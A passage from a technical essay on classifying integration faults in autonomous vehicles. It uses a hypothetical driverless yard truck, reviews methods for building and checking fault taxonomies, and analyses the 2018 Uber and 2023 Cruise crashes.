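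According to the handbook, engineers should treat a wrong input to a function as a failure of the preceding function. In the case of the truck's offset, the planner received a distance that was two metres too long, so this rule puts the detector at fault, even though the detector had correctly reported the distance from the camera. The analysis works only if someone first defines a function for the whole connection, such as "give the planner the distance from the bumper to the person".

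*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme, developed for automated shuttle buses, that sorts faults by how software can detect them. A check can examine one part of the system or compare several. It can use the content of the data or information about the data, such as message rates and delays. For checks that compare content from several parts, the scheme also distinguishes sequential data, where one part's output depends on another's, from parallel data, which come from independent sources.

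A sequential check can focus on one stretch of the chain, but it relies on the earlier data being correct. Comparing the detector's list with the tracker's would not reveal the offset, because both contain the same wrong distance. A parallel comparison with the lidar would reveal it, but would not show which of the two was wrong. A miscalibrated camera could trigger the same check, so this scheme helps an engineer design a monitor but not identify what to repair.

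A robot that works far from its operators needs fault categories that it can use itself. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) studies reports from 445 dives by the underwater robot Sentry. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives, but only 24 ended in mission failure. The paper describes each failure by its cause (hardware, software, environment or human error), the conditions in which it occurs, and its effect. An effect can end the mission, change the robot's behaviour, or cause gradual damage that is not yet noticeable.

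The conditions are the most useful part for the truck. Thierauf and Scheutz describe a sensor that always stops midway through a dive. The cause could be a setting that switches the sensor off after a certain time, even though depth might seem to be responsible. Similarly, if the truck's late braking begins in the same week as a new speed limit, the limit may not be the cause.

The four causes fit integration faults less well. On one dive, a methane sensor attached to Sentry's recovery hook created uneven drag, and the robot had trouble steering above 0.6 metres per second. Neither the sensor nor the robot had broken, yet the nearest category is hardware. The scheme has a subcategory for software components that work as expected but fail to exchange critical information. The truck's offset fits there, although an investigator could also call it a human error in the specification.

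The next table compares the offset with the queue fault:

| Scheme | Two-metre offset | Images waiting in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Avizienis and colleagues (faults) | Permanent, accidental development fault in software | The same |
| Campean and colleagues | Excessive: the distance is too long | Delayed |
| Orf and colleagues | Compare content from independent sources | Compare times at the detector's input and output |
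| Thierauf and Scheutz | Software, constant, changes behaviour | Software, intermittent, changes behaviour |

The 2021 taxonomy by Allsopp and colleagues is the closest in purpose to what the truck's owner needs, since it is meant to lead from a fault to a mitigation. In their abstract, they describe it as a working version and mention possible further work.

### Seven assumptions and how to choose between them

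The seven categories applied to the truck are a synthesis, not a published standard. Each corresponds to an assumption that a mitigation must restore. To classify a fault, an engineer asks the questions below in order and stops at the first "yes".

| Question | Category | Assumption to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Was an assumption true until someone updated a component? | Change fault | The component still behaves as others expect. |
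| Did a component or person block, override or weaken a correct action or a safeguard? | Authority conflict | Whoever should have the final say can act. |
| Would the same data have been safe if they had arrived on time, in order and at the expected rate? | Timing fault | The data describe current conditions. |
| Were the data correct by the sender's definition but wrong by the receiver's? | Meaning mismatch | Both sides interpret the data the same way. |
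| Did one learned component's error mislead another, or did errors in several add up or share a cause? | Interaction between AI components | Each can cope with the others' errors, and backups fail independently. |
| Did an AI component receive input unlike its development data, and did the system treat the output as valid? | Unsupported input | The component operates only in conditions it can handle. |
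| Did an AI component give a wrong output for a supported input, with no safe response elsewhere? | Unhandled wrong output | The system stays safe when the component is wrong. |

The order matters because many faults that belong in other categories could also fit the last one. An unsupported input usually leads to a wrong output, and so does an error passed on by another model. If every answer is "no", the engineer should record the fault as "other". Several similar faults under "other" would suggest that the list needs another category.

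Change faults need a second label, so after finding one, the engineer continues down the list to identify what the update broke. If a replacement camera shifts every position, for example, the fault is a change fault with a meaning mismatch as its second label. A separate category for change faults is useful because the depot can often go back to the old version before anyone knows which assumption failed, although making the update a facet would be tidier, since it concerns when the fault appeared.

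### Difficult boundaries

A change can expose a fault that already existed. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error. The truck's detector was already sending outdated lists at 15 km/h, and the higher speed limit only made the delay dangerous. Restoring the old limit would prevent the collision, but the assumption that the lists were current was already false. This is a timing fault because the change did not invalidate any assumption that had previously been true.

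Timing faults can resemble unsupported inputs. Suppose the movement predictor is designed to receive ten positions a second but receives five. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 28 centimetres between positions instead of 14, and a predictor that counts positions to measure time calculates a speed of 2.8 m/s. Its training data may not have included such a path, but this is still a timing fault, because the same walk reported at the expected rate would have produced a normal forecast. Snow on the lens is an unsupported input, because the detector would have just as much trouble with a snowy image that arrived on time.

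The wrong timestamps could also be classified as a meaning mismatch, since the detector's output code records when it sent the list and the tracker needs the time of the image. But they do little harm unless images are delayed in the queue, so the fault falls under the timing question first. The engineer should still correct the timestamps, or the tracker cannot reject the next late list.

Whether an output is wrong or misread can depend on its definition. An example is the person behind the pallet, before the depot added the movement predictor. The old detector's rectangles were supposed to reach the feet, so one that stopped at the knee was a wrong output. The new detector's rectangles cover only the visible part of a person, so the same rectangle is correct, but the code that takes its lower edge for the feet misreads it. This is a meaning mismatch, and its main category is change fault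 because it arrived with an update. An engineer who had only the image and the rectangle would need the supplier's definition to tell the two cases apart.

Whether a fault is classed as an unsupported input or an unhandled wrong output also depends on what conditions the developers recorded. According to the truck's record, a mostly hidden worker is an unsupported input, whereas someone standing in the open on a dry day is a supported one. If nobody recorded any conditions, the engineer has to compare the image with the data used to develop the detector, and two engineers may disagree about whether they are similar enough.

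A predictor trained on clean paths also receives unfamiliar input when the tracker's positions jump. If the learned detector causes the jumps, the fault belongs under interaction between AI components, because fixing it involves both models and keeping the truck out of certain weather probably would not help.

Authority conflicts can also involve wrong outputs. If the detector misses a person and the planner therefore cancels a lidar stop, the fault is an authority conflict because the truck already had a safe response. The engineer should restore the lidar stop's authority. If the truck had never had a lidar stop or any other safe response, the fault would be an unhandled wrong output, and the engineer would have to add a safe response.

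### Deliberate attacks and hardware failures

Attacks may deserve their own category. Landwehr and colleagues point out that code reviews and testing can reduce accidental flaws but are much less likely to help against malicious ones. If most serious flaws were malicious, a company might do better to spend on penetration testing and hiring trustworthy programmers.

Landwehr and colleagues treat viruses as flaws. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats the objection that the flaw is the defect that let the virus in. Avizienis and colleagues similarly write that an external fault, such as an attack, needs an existing internal weakness to do harm. On the truck, an attacker could exploit a timing fault by flooding the network to delay the detector's lists, an unsupported input by wearing a printed pattern that the detector cannot handle, or a change fault by tampering with an update. In each case,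 the engineer has to restore the same assumption as if the cause had been accidental.

A facet is therefore enough to record that someone acted deliberately, but engineers need to consider it when they choose how strong a mitigation should be. The tracker's two-second memory covers most accidental gaps in detection, but an attacker can make a gap last three seconds. An attack that sends the planner a forged list of people fits the categories poorly, because no component has misread or mistimed anything and the AI component has produced no output. It belongs under "other", and the remedy is to check that the message came from the detector.

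The taxonomy excludes random hardware faults because they are defects within a part, and engineers also have established methods for handling them. If the lidar's laser wears out, replacing it fixes the truck, and the fault involved no mistaken assumption about another component. The system's response to a broken part can still contain an integration fault. For example, the loose camera connector was a hardware fault, but the ambiguous empty list that followed was a meaning mismatch.

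Intermittent faults, which come and go, are harder to classify. FAME's *Fault* (2025), a glossary entry based on ISO 26262, notes that they can occur when a part is about to break down, but that systematic faults such as timing irregularities can also cause them. On the truck, a loose connector or an overloaded computer could make a person disappear from the tracker for a few seconds. To check for a timing fault, a technician can park the truck and load its computer heavily. If the person disappears every time the load rises, the cause is probably timing, and a new connector will not help.

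## Building a taxonomy from evidence and testing it

The seven categories follow from an argument about which assumption a mitigation has to restore. Someone still has to collect real faults and have several people sort them to find out whether the categories cover the faults that occur in practice, and whether two engineers would put the same fault in the same category.

Researchers have a fairly settled way of doing this. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, combined labelled bug reports with interviews and a survey, and later studies of faults have used much the same ingredients. The procedure has eight steps:

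1. Decide what counts as one fault.
2. Choose sources, such as issue trackers, incident reports, interviews and hazard analyses.
3. Filter out everything that is not a fault of the kind in question.
4. Have at least two people label each case without seeing each other's labels.
5. Group similar labels into categories, and similar categories into broader ones.
6. Record the disagreements, resolve them by discussion or with a third person, and sharpen the definitions that caused them.
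7. Stop when new cases no longer add a category.
8. Ask people who took no part in the work to check the result.

The first step, deciding what counts as one fault, can change every later number. Gregor, Skalski and Pretschner, in *Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices*, found 51 faults in a demonstration system for booking train tickets, but only 27 when they counted the same mistake in several programs once. Similarly, if a technician copies a wrong camera angle to five yard trucks, the depot could count one fault because there was one mistake, or five because five trucks need correcting. Either count is reasonable, as long as everyone uses the same one.

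Filtering usually removes far more than it keeps. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied programs that connect language models to outside tools through a common standard. They started with 9,742 closed issues, kept 3,282 bug reports and labelled the 407 that concerned the standard itself. To choose a language model for picking out the bugs, they tested nine on 40 issues they had labelled by hand. The best two were right 77 per cent of the time.

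For a filter, accuracy matters less than recall, the share of real faults that it keeps. A reader can discard a feature request that slipped through but will never see a fault that the filter removed. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the language model GPT-4.1 on 68 hand-labelled items. The model reached 83 per cent accuracy and 97 per cent recall, a good balance for this purpose, though the sample is small.

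### When to stop

Humbatova and colleagues labelled their documents in six rounds. They began building a hierarchy in the fourth and stopped when a round added no new category above the lowest level.

| Stage | Items examined | New upper categories | New lowest-level types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 126 documents | 19 | 10 |
| Round 5 | 345 documents | 3 | 21 |
| Round 6 | 315 documents | 0 | 13 |
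| Interviews | 297 passages | 2 | 27 |

The last round still produced 13 new types, and the interviews then added two upper categories that had not appeared in the 1,059 documents. A finding of "no new categories" therefore holds only for the level of detail and the kind of source examined.

*Source Code Hotspots* (2026), which classifies the reasons why some lines of code keep changing, uses a formula called the Chao1 estimator to judge when labelling can stop. Let S be the number of types seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The estimated total is:

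S + f₁²/(2f₂)

If the depot has found 20 types of fault, six of them only once and three only twice, the estimate is 20 + 36/6 = 26, so about six types are probably still missing. Many one-off types suggest that the next batch will contain new ones. Like the stopping rule, the formula only covers types that more data from the same source would reveal.

Another check is to set some cases aside until the categories seem finished, then classify them. In *Characterizing the Landscape of Open-Source Satellite Software* (2026), the last 30 per cent of projects required four new categories. Each contained at most three projects, and the researchers considered their taxonomy reasonably stable. That is a fair conclusion for a list of software purposes, but small categories matter more in a fault taxonomy because even one with three members might include a fault that injures somebody.

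### Three worked models

| | Humbatova and colleagues | *A Taxonomy of Integration relevant Faults for Microservice Testing* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Software that uses neural networks | Applications made up of many small programs | AI agents |
| Sources | GitHub, Stack Overflow, 20 interviews | Published taxonomies, 10 interviews | 40 GitHub projects |
| Sample | 1,059 documents, 297 interview passages | 10 interviews | 385 of 13,602 items |
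| Raters | At least two per document | Two per interview | Two, who met after every 25 items |
| Result | 5 main categories, 92 types | 6 main categories, 61 lower ones | 14 categories, 34 types |
| Outside check | 21 people; at least half had met 13 of 15 categories | 16 people; at least half had met 21 of 23 categories | 145 people; 83.8% said it covered the faults they had met |

Humbatova and colleagues had trouble finding relevant faults. In a random sample of 100 GitHub items, 97 had nothing to do with neural networks. They then kept only the GitHub items that contained at least one of 105 keywords, such as "layer" or "train". Even so, only 149 of the 1,059 documents they labelled described a relevant fault.

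The interviews opened with a general question about what problems people had met, to avoid steering their answers. Two team members then marked up each transcript. They gave the same passage different labels only six times, but in 196 cases one of them marked a passage that the other had not. Deciding whether a passage described a fault was evidently harder than labelling the fault, and a depot that asks two engineers to read its incident log can expect the same difficulty.

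The microservice study is the closest model for the truck, although it is not about AI, because its faults arise between programs that different teams may have written. The study applied a 2007 taxonomy for an older kind of service software to its interviews and added new categories where none fitted. One interview example closely resembles the truck's ambiguous message from the detector. One program sent an empty list on the assumption that the other would handle it suitably, but it did not. The depot could start from the seven categories in the same way.

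The researchers also deleted any inherited category that no interviewee had mentioned, which is risky with ten interviews. If 19 per cent of practitioners have encountered a fault, there is about a 12 per cent chance (0.81¹⁰) that none of ten randomly chosen interviewees has encountered it. For a fault that 5 per cent have encountered, the chance is 60 per cent. A team that builds a taxonomy for a safety-critical vehicle should keep such categories and mark them as unobserved.

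Shah and colleagues studied programs in which a language model plans steps and uses tools. They chose their sample size with the usual formula for estimating a percentage, where z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, p = 0.5 is the most cautious assumption and e = 0.05 is the margin of error:

n = z²p(1 − p)/e² ≈ 385

A sample of this size shows fairly well how often common faults occur, but it can miss rare ones. If one item in a thousand describes a particular fault, a random sample of 385 has a 68 per cent chance of containing no example of it. The depot should add known dangerous cases by hand and exclude them when calculating percentages.

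The paper also shows how much the counts depend on how people define the categories. In one of its tables of root causes, mismatched data formats rank first, with 101 faults. In another, changes in outside software rank first, with 73, and data mismatches second, with 66. The tables account for only 361 and 375 of the 385 faults. The revised taxonomy has 34 types in 14 categories, but one passage still gives 37 types in 13. Anyone who builds a taxonomy should check that every case has a place and that the totals match, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the missing cases were ambiguous or lost.

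Some of the associations in the paper rest on very few cases. Shah and colleagues report a lift of 181.5 between failed logins and faulty renewal of login tokens, meaning the two occurred together 181.5 times as often as they would by chance. Among 385 faults, a lift that high is possible only if neither label appears more than twice.

All three surveys tested whether practitioners recognised the categories. That is useful, but a person can recognise a category without being able to use it. Respondents to the first two surveys suggested 14 missing faults, seven in each survey. The researchers found that eight of these, three from the first survey and five from the second, already fitted existing categories that the respondents had failed to find. They suspected that the survey's descriptions had contained too few examples. A stricter check is to give outsiders real cases and see how they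 classify them.

### What different sources reveal and hide

| Source | Reveals | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Issue trackers and code changes | The defect and its repair | Faults that nobody reported, and wrong settings on a single vehicle |
| Question-and-answer sites | What people find confusing | Many problems of experienced teams |
| Interviews | Faults that people fixed without writing anything down | What people have forgotten or would rather not mention |
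| Incident reports | What happened in operation and who was in danger | Faults that a safeguard caught, and often the cause |
| Hazard analyses | Dangerous faults that have not happened yet | How often they would happen, and anything the analysts did not imagine |
| Tests of the whole system | Faults that someone can reproduce | Conditions that the testers did not create or had already put right |

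Humbatova and colleagues compared several of these sources directly. Too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the documents, whereas incorrect use of a software library's functions came up only in the documents, ten times. This is understandable, since a programmer can ask strangers why a function call fails but can't ask them for more data. Interviewees who were among the most active answerers on Stack Overflow agreed that its questions do not fully represent the problems of real projects.

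Preparing for a test can hide faults too. Gregor and colleagues found no faults in the ticket-booking system's environment, such as incompatible software versions. They suspected this was because the student testers had updated the external software before they began. The truck's owner could make the same mistake by cleaning every lens and recalibrating every camera on the morning of a test.

For the truck, incident reports and a hazard analysis are the best sources to start with. The reports cover what has happened in the yard, and the analysis can include accidents that haven't happened yet, such as the truck hitting a person. Interviews with drivers and maintenance staff would then add workarounds that nobody logs, such as a habit of restarting the detector after lunch.

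### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two raters often agree, the category definitions may be clear, or the raters may simply be using the same popular label most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Suppose two engineers sort 100 faults into "interface" and "model":

| | Second engineer: interface | Second engineer: model |
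|---|---|---|
| First engineer: interface | 40 | 10 |
| First engineer: model | 10 | 40 |

The two engineers agree on 80 of the 100 faults, so pₒ = 0.8. Each labels half the faults "interface" and half "model". If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "interface" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of cases and "model" in another 25 per cent, so pₑ = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the engineers achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

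A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Source Code Hotspots* reports a kappa of 0.61 and describes it as substantial, so the two engineers' kappa of 0.60 would fall just short of that label. The label matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate. With 100 faults, the standard error is roughly √(0.8 × 0.2/100)/0.5 = 0.08, so the 95 per cent range for kappa runs from about 0.44 to 0.76.

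A kappa of 0.6 justifies keeping the two categories and refining their definitions. It also supports a rough statement such as "both kinds are common", but not a precise percentage, because the share of interface faults could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, depending on how the 20 disputed cases are settled. The depot should not let one engineer's label decide the mitigation, since the other engineer would have chosen a different label in a fifth of cases. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two engineers who both blame the model whenever the truck brakes late will agree even when the model is not at fault.

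The same 80 per cent agreement can also be slightly worse than chance. Suppose the engineers agree on 80 "model" faults and no "interface" faults, and their 20 disagreements are split evenly as before. Each engineer then uses "model" 90 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is −0.11.

A simple rate of conflicts is hard to interpret because reviewers can agree by chance. Humbatova and colleagues discussed 10.48 per cent of their documents in meetings, an apparent agreement rate of nearly 90 per cent. But 86 per cent of the documents contained no relevant fault, and two people who each dismissed 86 per cent at random would both dismiss 74 per cent. The original pairs may also have disagreed on more than 10.48 per cent of the documents, because a third person tried to settle each disagreement before it reached a meeting.

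Readers should check what the raters agreed on. Shah and colleagues report a kappa of 0.32 in a first round and 0.83 after they clarified their criteria, but this measures agreement on which software projects to include. They report no kappa for the fault labels. Their survey had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9, which measures how consistently people rated the different categories. Respondents who approved of every category, some more strongly than others, would produce a high alpha even if they had never classified a fault.

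Language models can serve as extra raters. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from four vendors labelled 18 defects using categories that one person had devised. Kappa was 0.80 for the category. The paper treats this as evidence that the descriptions distinguish the categories, but not as a replacement for human raters. That caution seems right, because models trained on similar text may share a misunderstanding. They are still an easy way to find a confusing definition before asking engineers to spend a day on the labelling.

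### Four ways a taxonomy fails

A large "other" category is the easiest flaw to notice in a taxonomy, unless its name makes it sound more meaningful. When Gregor and colleagues applied an older microservice taxonomy to their 27 types of fault, 13 fell into a category called "Internal Fault". These included infinite loops, missing input checks and conditions in the wrong order, whose repairs have little in common.

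To test for this, the depot can collect faults that were not used to build the taxonomy and set a limit beforehand, say 10 per cent, on how many may be classed as "other". It should also check the largest named category, because widening a definition is an easy way to meet the limit. A category is too broad if its faults need different mitigations. Gregor and colleagues also tried the newer integration taxonomy on the six types of integration fault among their 27. Three fitted an existing lower category, and the other three needed a new one for programs that granted access they should have refused. Six types are too few for a reliable percentage, but testing them revealed a gap that the survey of 16 practitioners had missed.

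Categories can also overlap. The integration taxonomy illustrates its categories for incompatible components and incompatible interfaces with the same two examples, one program sending XML where another expects JSON and one using dollars where another uses euros. In the survey, 94 per cent of respondents had met the first category and 69 per cent the second, so they presumably saw some difference, but a new rater could not tell from the examples what it is.

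A team can find overlapping categories by counting which pairs the raters confuse. In the study with language models, the disagreements clustered on a single boundary, which is easier to fix than confusion across all the categories. For the truck, the pair to watch is probably unsupported input and unhandled wrong output. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) offers a good model for the test. The researchers fixed the definitions first, then had three people who had not helped to write them label 5,004 reviews. They calculated agreement for each category from the labels given before any discussion. After changing a definition, a team needs new cases to test it, because raters remember how they settled the old ones.

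The third mistake is to treat frequency as a measure of risk. In the microservice survey, three of the 16 respondents had found their software connecting to the wrong program, and all three rated the severity as high. Twelve had encountered badly formatted descriptions of a program, but only two of them rated the severity as high. A team that ranked these faults by frequency would address the formatting before the wrong connections.

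Suppose the depot records 40 meaning mismatches and two authority conflicts a year. If one mismatch in 1,000 and one authority conflict in ten would injure someone, the expected injuries are 0.04 and 0.2 a year, so the rarer category is five times as dangerous. The test is to rank the categories by count, then by count multiplied by the chance of serious harm. If the order changes, counts alone should not set priorities. More than one person should estimate the chances of harm, using the hazard analysis. The four language models agreed less often on severity than on category (72 per cent against 83 per cent), and people may also find severity harder to judge.

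Finally, open-source bugs may be a poor substitute for faults in deployed systems. Of the 385 faults that Shah and colleagues analysed, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. A percentage based on 37 cases has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with five for all 385. The researchers also included only popular Python projects, and only problems that someone had closed or fixed. These choices are reasonable for a study of open-source software, but the resulting sample may miss faults involving a driverless truck's brakes, the weather or maintenance.

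The depot can check whether the published taxonomy transfers by classifying its own incidents with the same definitions. If several incidents fit none of the categories, the taxonomy does not transfer, however many people endorsed it. If 30 incidents in a row all fit, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if nearly 10 per cent of all incidents fell outside the taxonomy, 30 in a row would still fit about one time in 20.

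## Classifying real failures

The yard truck's faults are invented, so they may fit the seven categories better than real ones would. Four documented events are a harder test: a fatal collision with an Uber test vehicle in 2018, the dragging of a pedestrian by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, a Waymo recall in early 2024, and a crash of two Amazon delivery drones into a crane in 2025. For each event, an engineer needs to know the order in which things happened, what each component did, which assumption failed, which category fits, and what the company changed.

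The test by repair helps determine how many faults an event had. An event had two faults if either of two repairs, made alone, would have prevented or reduced the harm.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the system's recorded data. The main entries below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), converted to metric units.

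| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label for the woman | Forecast of her path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
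| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The radar detected the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead, and the SUV needed only about 40 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. But whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. If a label lasted long enough for new positions to build up, the software assigned her the usual goal for that label, such as travelling along the lane for a car or bicycle. It never predicted that she would walk across the road. 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to pass to her right, still treating her as stationary, although she was walking from left to right.

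The path prediction relied on the assumption that a new label meant a new object. Keeping her earlier positions would have removed that assumption without improving the labels, so this was an integration fault. It fits best under unhandled wrong output if the labels came from a learned model, which is very likely for a system of this kind.

A second reader could classify the failure as unsupported input, because Uber's design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. An engineer might then choose a different mitigation, such as keeping the vehicle off roads where people cross that way or adding such crossings to the behaviour the software can forecast. Avoiding those roads would have been difficult, since operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Adding the crossings would have helped only if the software had labelled the woman a pedestrian, which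 it never did, whereas keeping her past positions would have helped whatever the label was.

#### The one-second pause

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then withheld braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not sound an alert when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

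Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. When the pause began, the SUV was travelling at 70 km/h, about 22 metres from the point of impact. It was already slowing slightly for a planned turn, and it hit the woman at 63 km/h. Uber had also limited increases in braking to 5 m/s² per second. By a rough calculation that ignores brake delay, braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 50 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber later adopted, and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

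The pause was an authority conflict, since one rule blocked a correct action. It was not a timing fault, even though the braking came too late, because the data had arrived on time. Someone else might call it an unhandled wrong output, since the system had no safe response when it recognised a hazard late. Both an authority conflict and an unhandled wrong output would lead to the same fix here, which is to let the system brake at once.

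#### The factory emergency braking

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the vehicle drove itself. The NTSB gives two reasons: the Volvo's radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize one of two braking commands. The equivalent on the yard truck would be to switch off the lidar stop whenever the planner was driving. The Uber case is a clear authority conflict, in which a new system disabled an existing safety function without fully replacing it.

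Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and because the SUV was travelling at about 69 km/h, the highest speed the pedestrian function was designed for.

#### The operator

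The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. The agency also cited contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of its operators.

Uber wrongly assumed that one operator would watch the road throughout a drive that rarely required them to intervene. The company had evidence against this assumption. Although it seldom checked its videos of operators, it found 18 who had broken its rule against phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. Replacing this operator would not have corrected the assumption or the three other faults.

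Relying wrongly on a person counts as an authority conflict. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, so another reader could classify the failure as a change fault. The 18 cases come from both before and after the change and do not show whether two operators were attentive enough. The label affects what an engineer would do first, because a change fault suggests putting the second person back immediately, whereas an authority conflict suggests monitoring the operator's attention and giving earlier alerts.

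#### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with repairs for all four faults:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could forecast that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- The system no longer paused before emergency braking, and it braked hard even if it could only soften a collision.
- The factory braking stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command had priority.
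- Two people rode in each vehicle, and Uber monitored operators' attention in real time.

Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h and tested only on a loop of about 1.6 kilometres in Pittsburgh. In its simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result supports the repairs for this crash, but the engineers already knew what they had to prevent.

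### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) released the analysis, with many technical passages blacked out, in a filing with a California regulator. Koopman (2024) reads the same material more critically in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

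| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | About 24 | The forecast paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision. |
| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 | 30 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres from the later point of impact. |
| −0.25 | 31 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | 30 | The front bumper hits her. The software registers a side impact. |
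| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | Up to 12 | It moves off to pull over and drags her about 6 metres. |
| 5.8 | Slowing | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good. |

#### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact to estimate where the car had been hit, then chose a response. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was visible, bent out towards the next lane. Her tracked position did not match her real one, so the software registered a side impact, which allowed the car to pull over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

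The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and kept the car moving. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the woman by then.

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. That does not rule out integration faults, and three different repairs would each probably have kept the car still:

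- The software could have treated the location of the impact as unknown when the tracking was poor. The existing design assumed that the tracked position was good enough to choose a response. This is an unhandled wrong output, if the tracking depended on a learned model.
- The car could have waited for a person's approval before moving after a collision. The design allowed the pull-over function to end a correct stop after 0.05 seconds, before any remote assistant could object. This is an authority conflict.
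- The map could have had the right label. This fits none of the seven categories well, because a map is not an AI component and the label was simply wrong. It belongs under "other". If the map's makers and the planner's developers had defined the edge differently, it would be a meaning mismatch, and the engineers would need to agree on a definition and recheck every label instead of correcting one.

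The two readings of the crash differ mainly over the first two repairs. According to Exponent, the root cause of the movement was that the car wrongly judged the collision to be a side impact. An engineer working from that diagnosis alone would improve the estimate of the impact's location, perhaps with sensors that cover the area under the car. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until someone had established where every vulnerable person was. That mitigation is stronger because it also works when the estimate is wrong for a reason nobody has thought of. However, a stationary car can block traffic, and Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded vehicles.

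In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company described the defect as the car attempting to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the October collision.

A wheel-speed check designed for another purpose finally stopped the car. Her body resisted the car's movement and made one wheel spin, which the check treated as a sign that the car could no longer drive properly. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

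#### Whether the first impact had a fault of its own

At 1.9 seconds before the Nissan and the pedestrian collided, the software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it used the predictions only to check whether anyone would enter the Cruise car's own path, and did not consider what would happen if two other road users collided.

One reader could call this failure a meaning mismatch, because the planner treated a forecast that no path would cross its own as a forecast that its lane would stay clear. Another could choose "other" because the planner lacked a function. "Other" seems slightly better, since there is no sign that anyone misread a definition. Both readers would have the planner slow down when the forecast paths of other nearby road users cross each other.

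Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. But that happened 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking, and software should be able to react in that time. Koopman's view that the car had time to stop therefore fits the figures better, although Exponent is probably right that most human drivers would not have stopped in time.

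Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It sped up because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane in time. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less margin for unexpected events.

### The Waymo recall over a towed pickup truck

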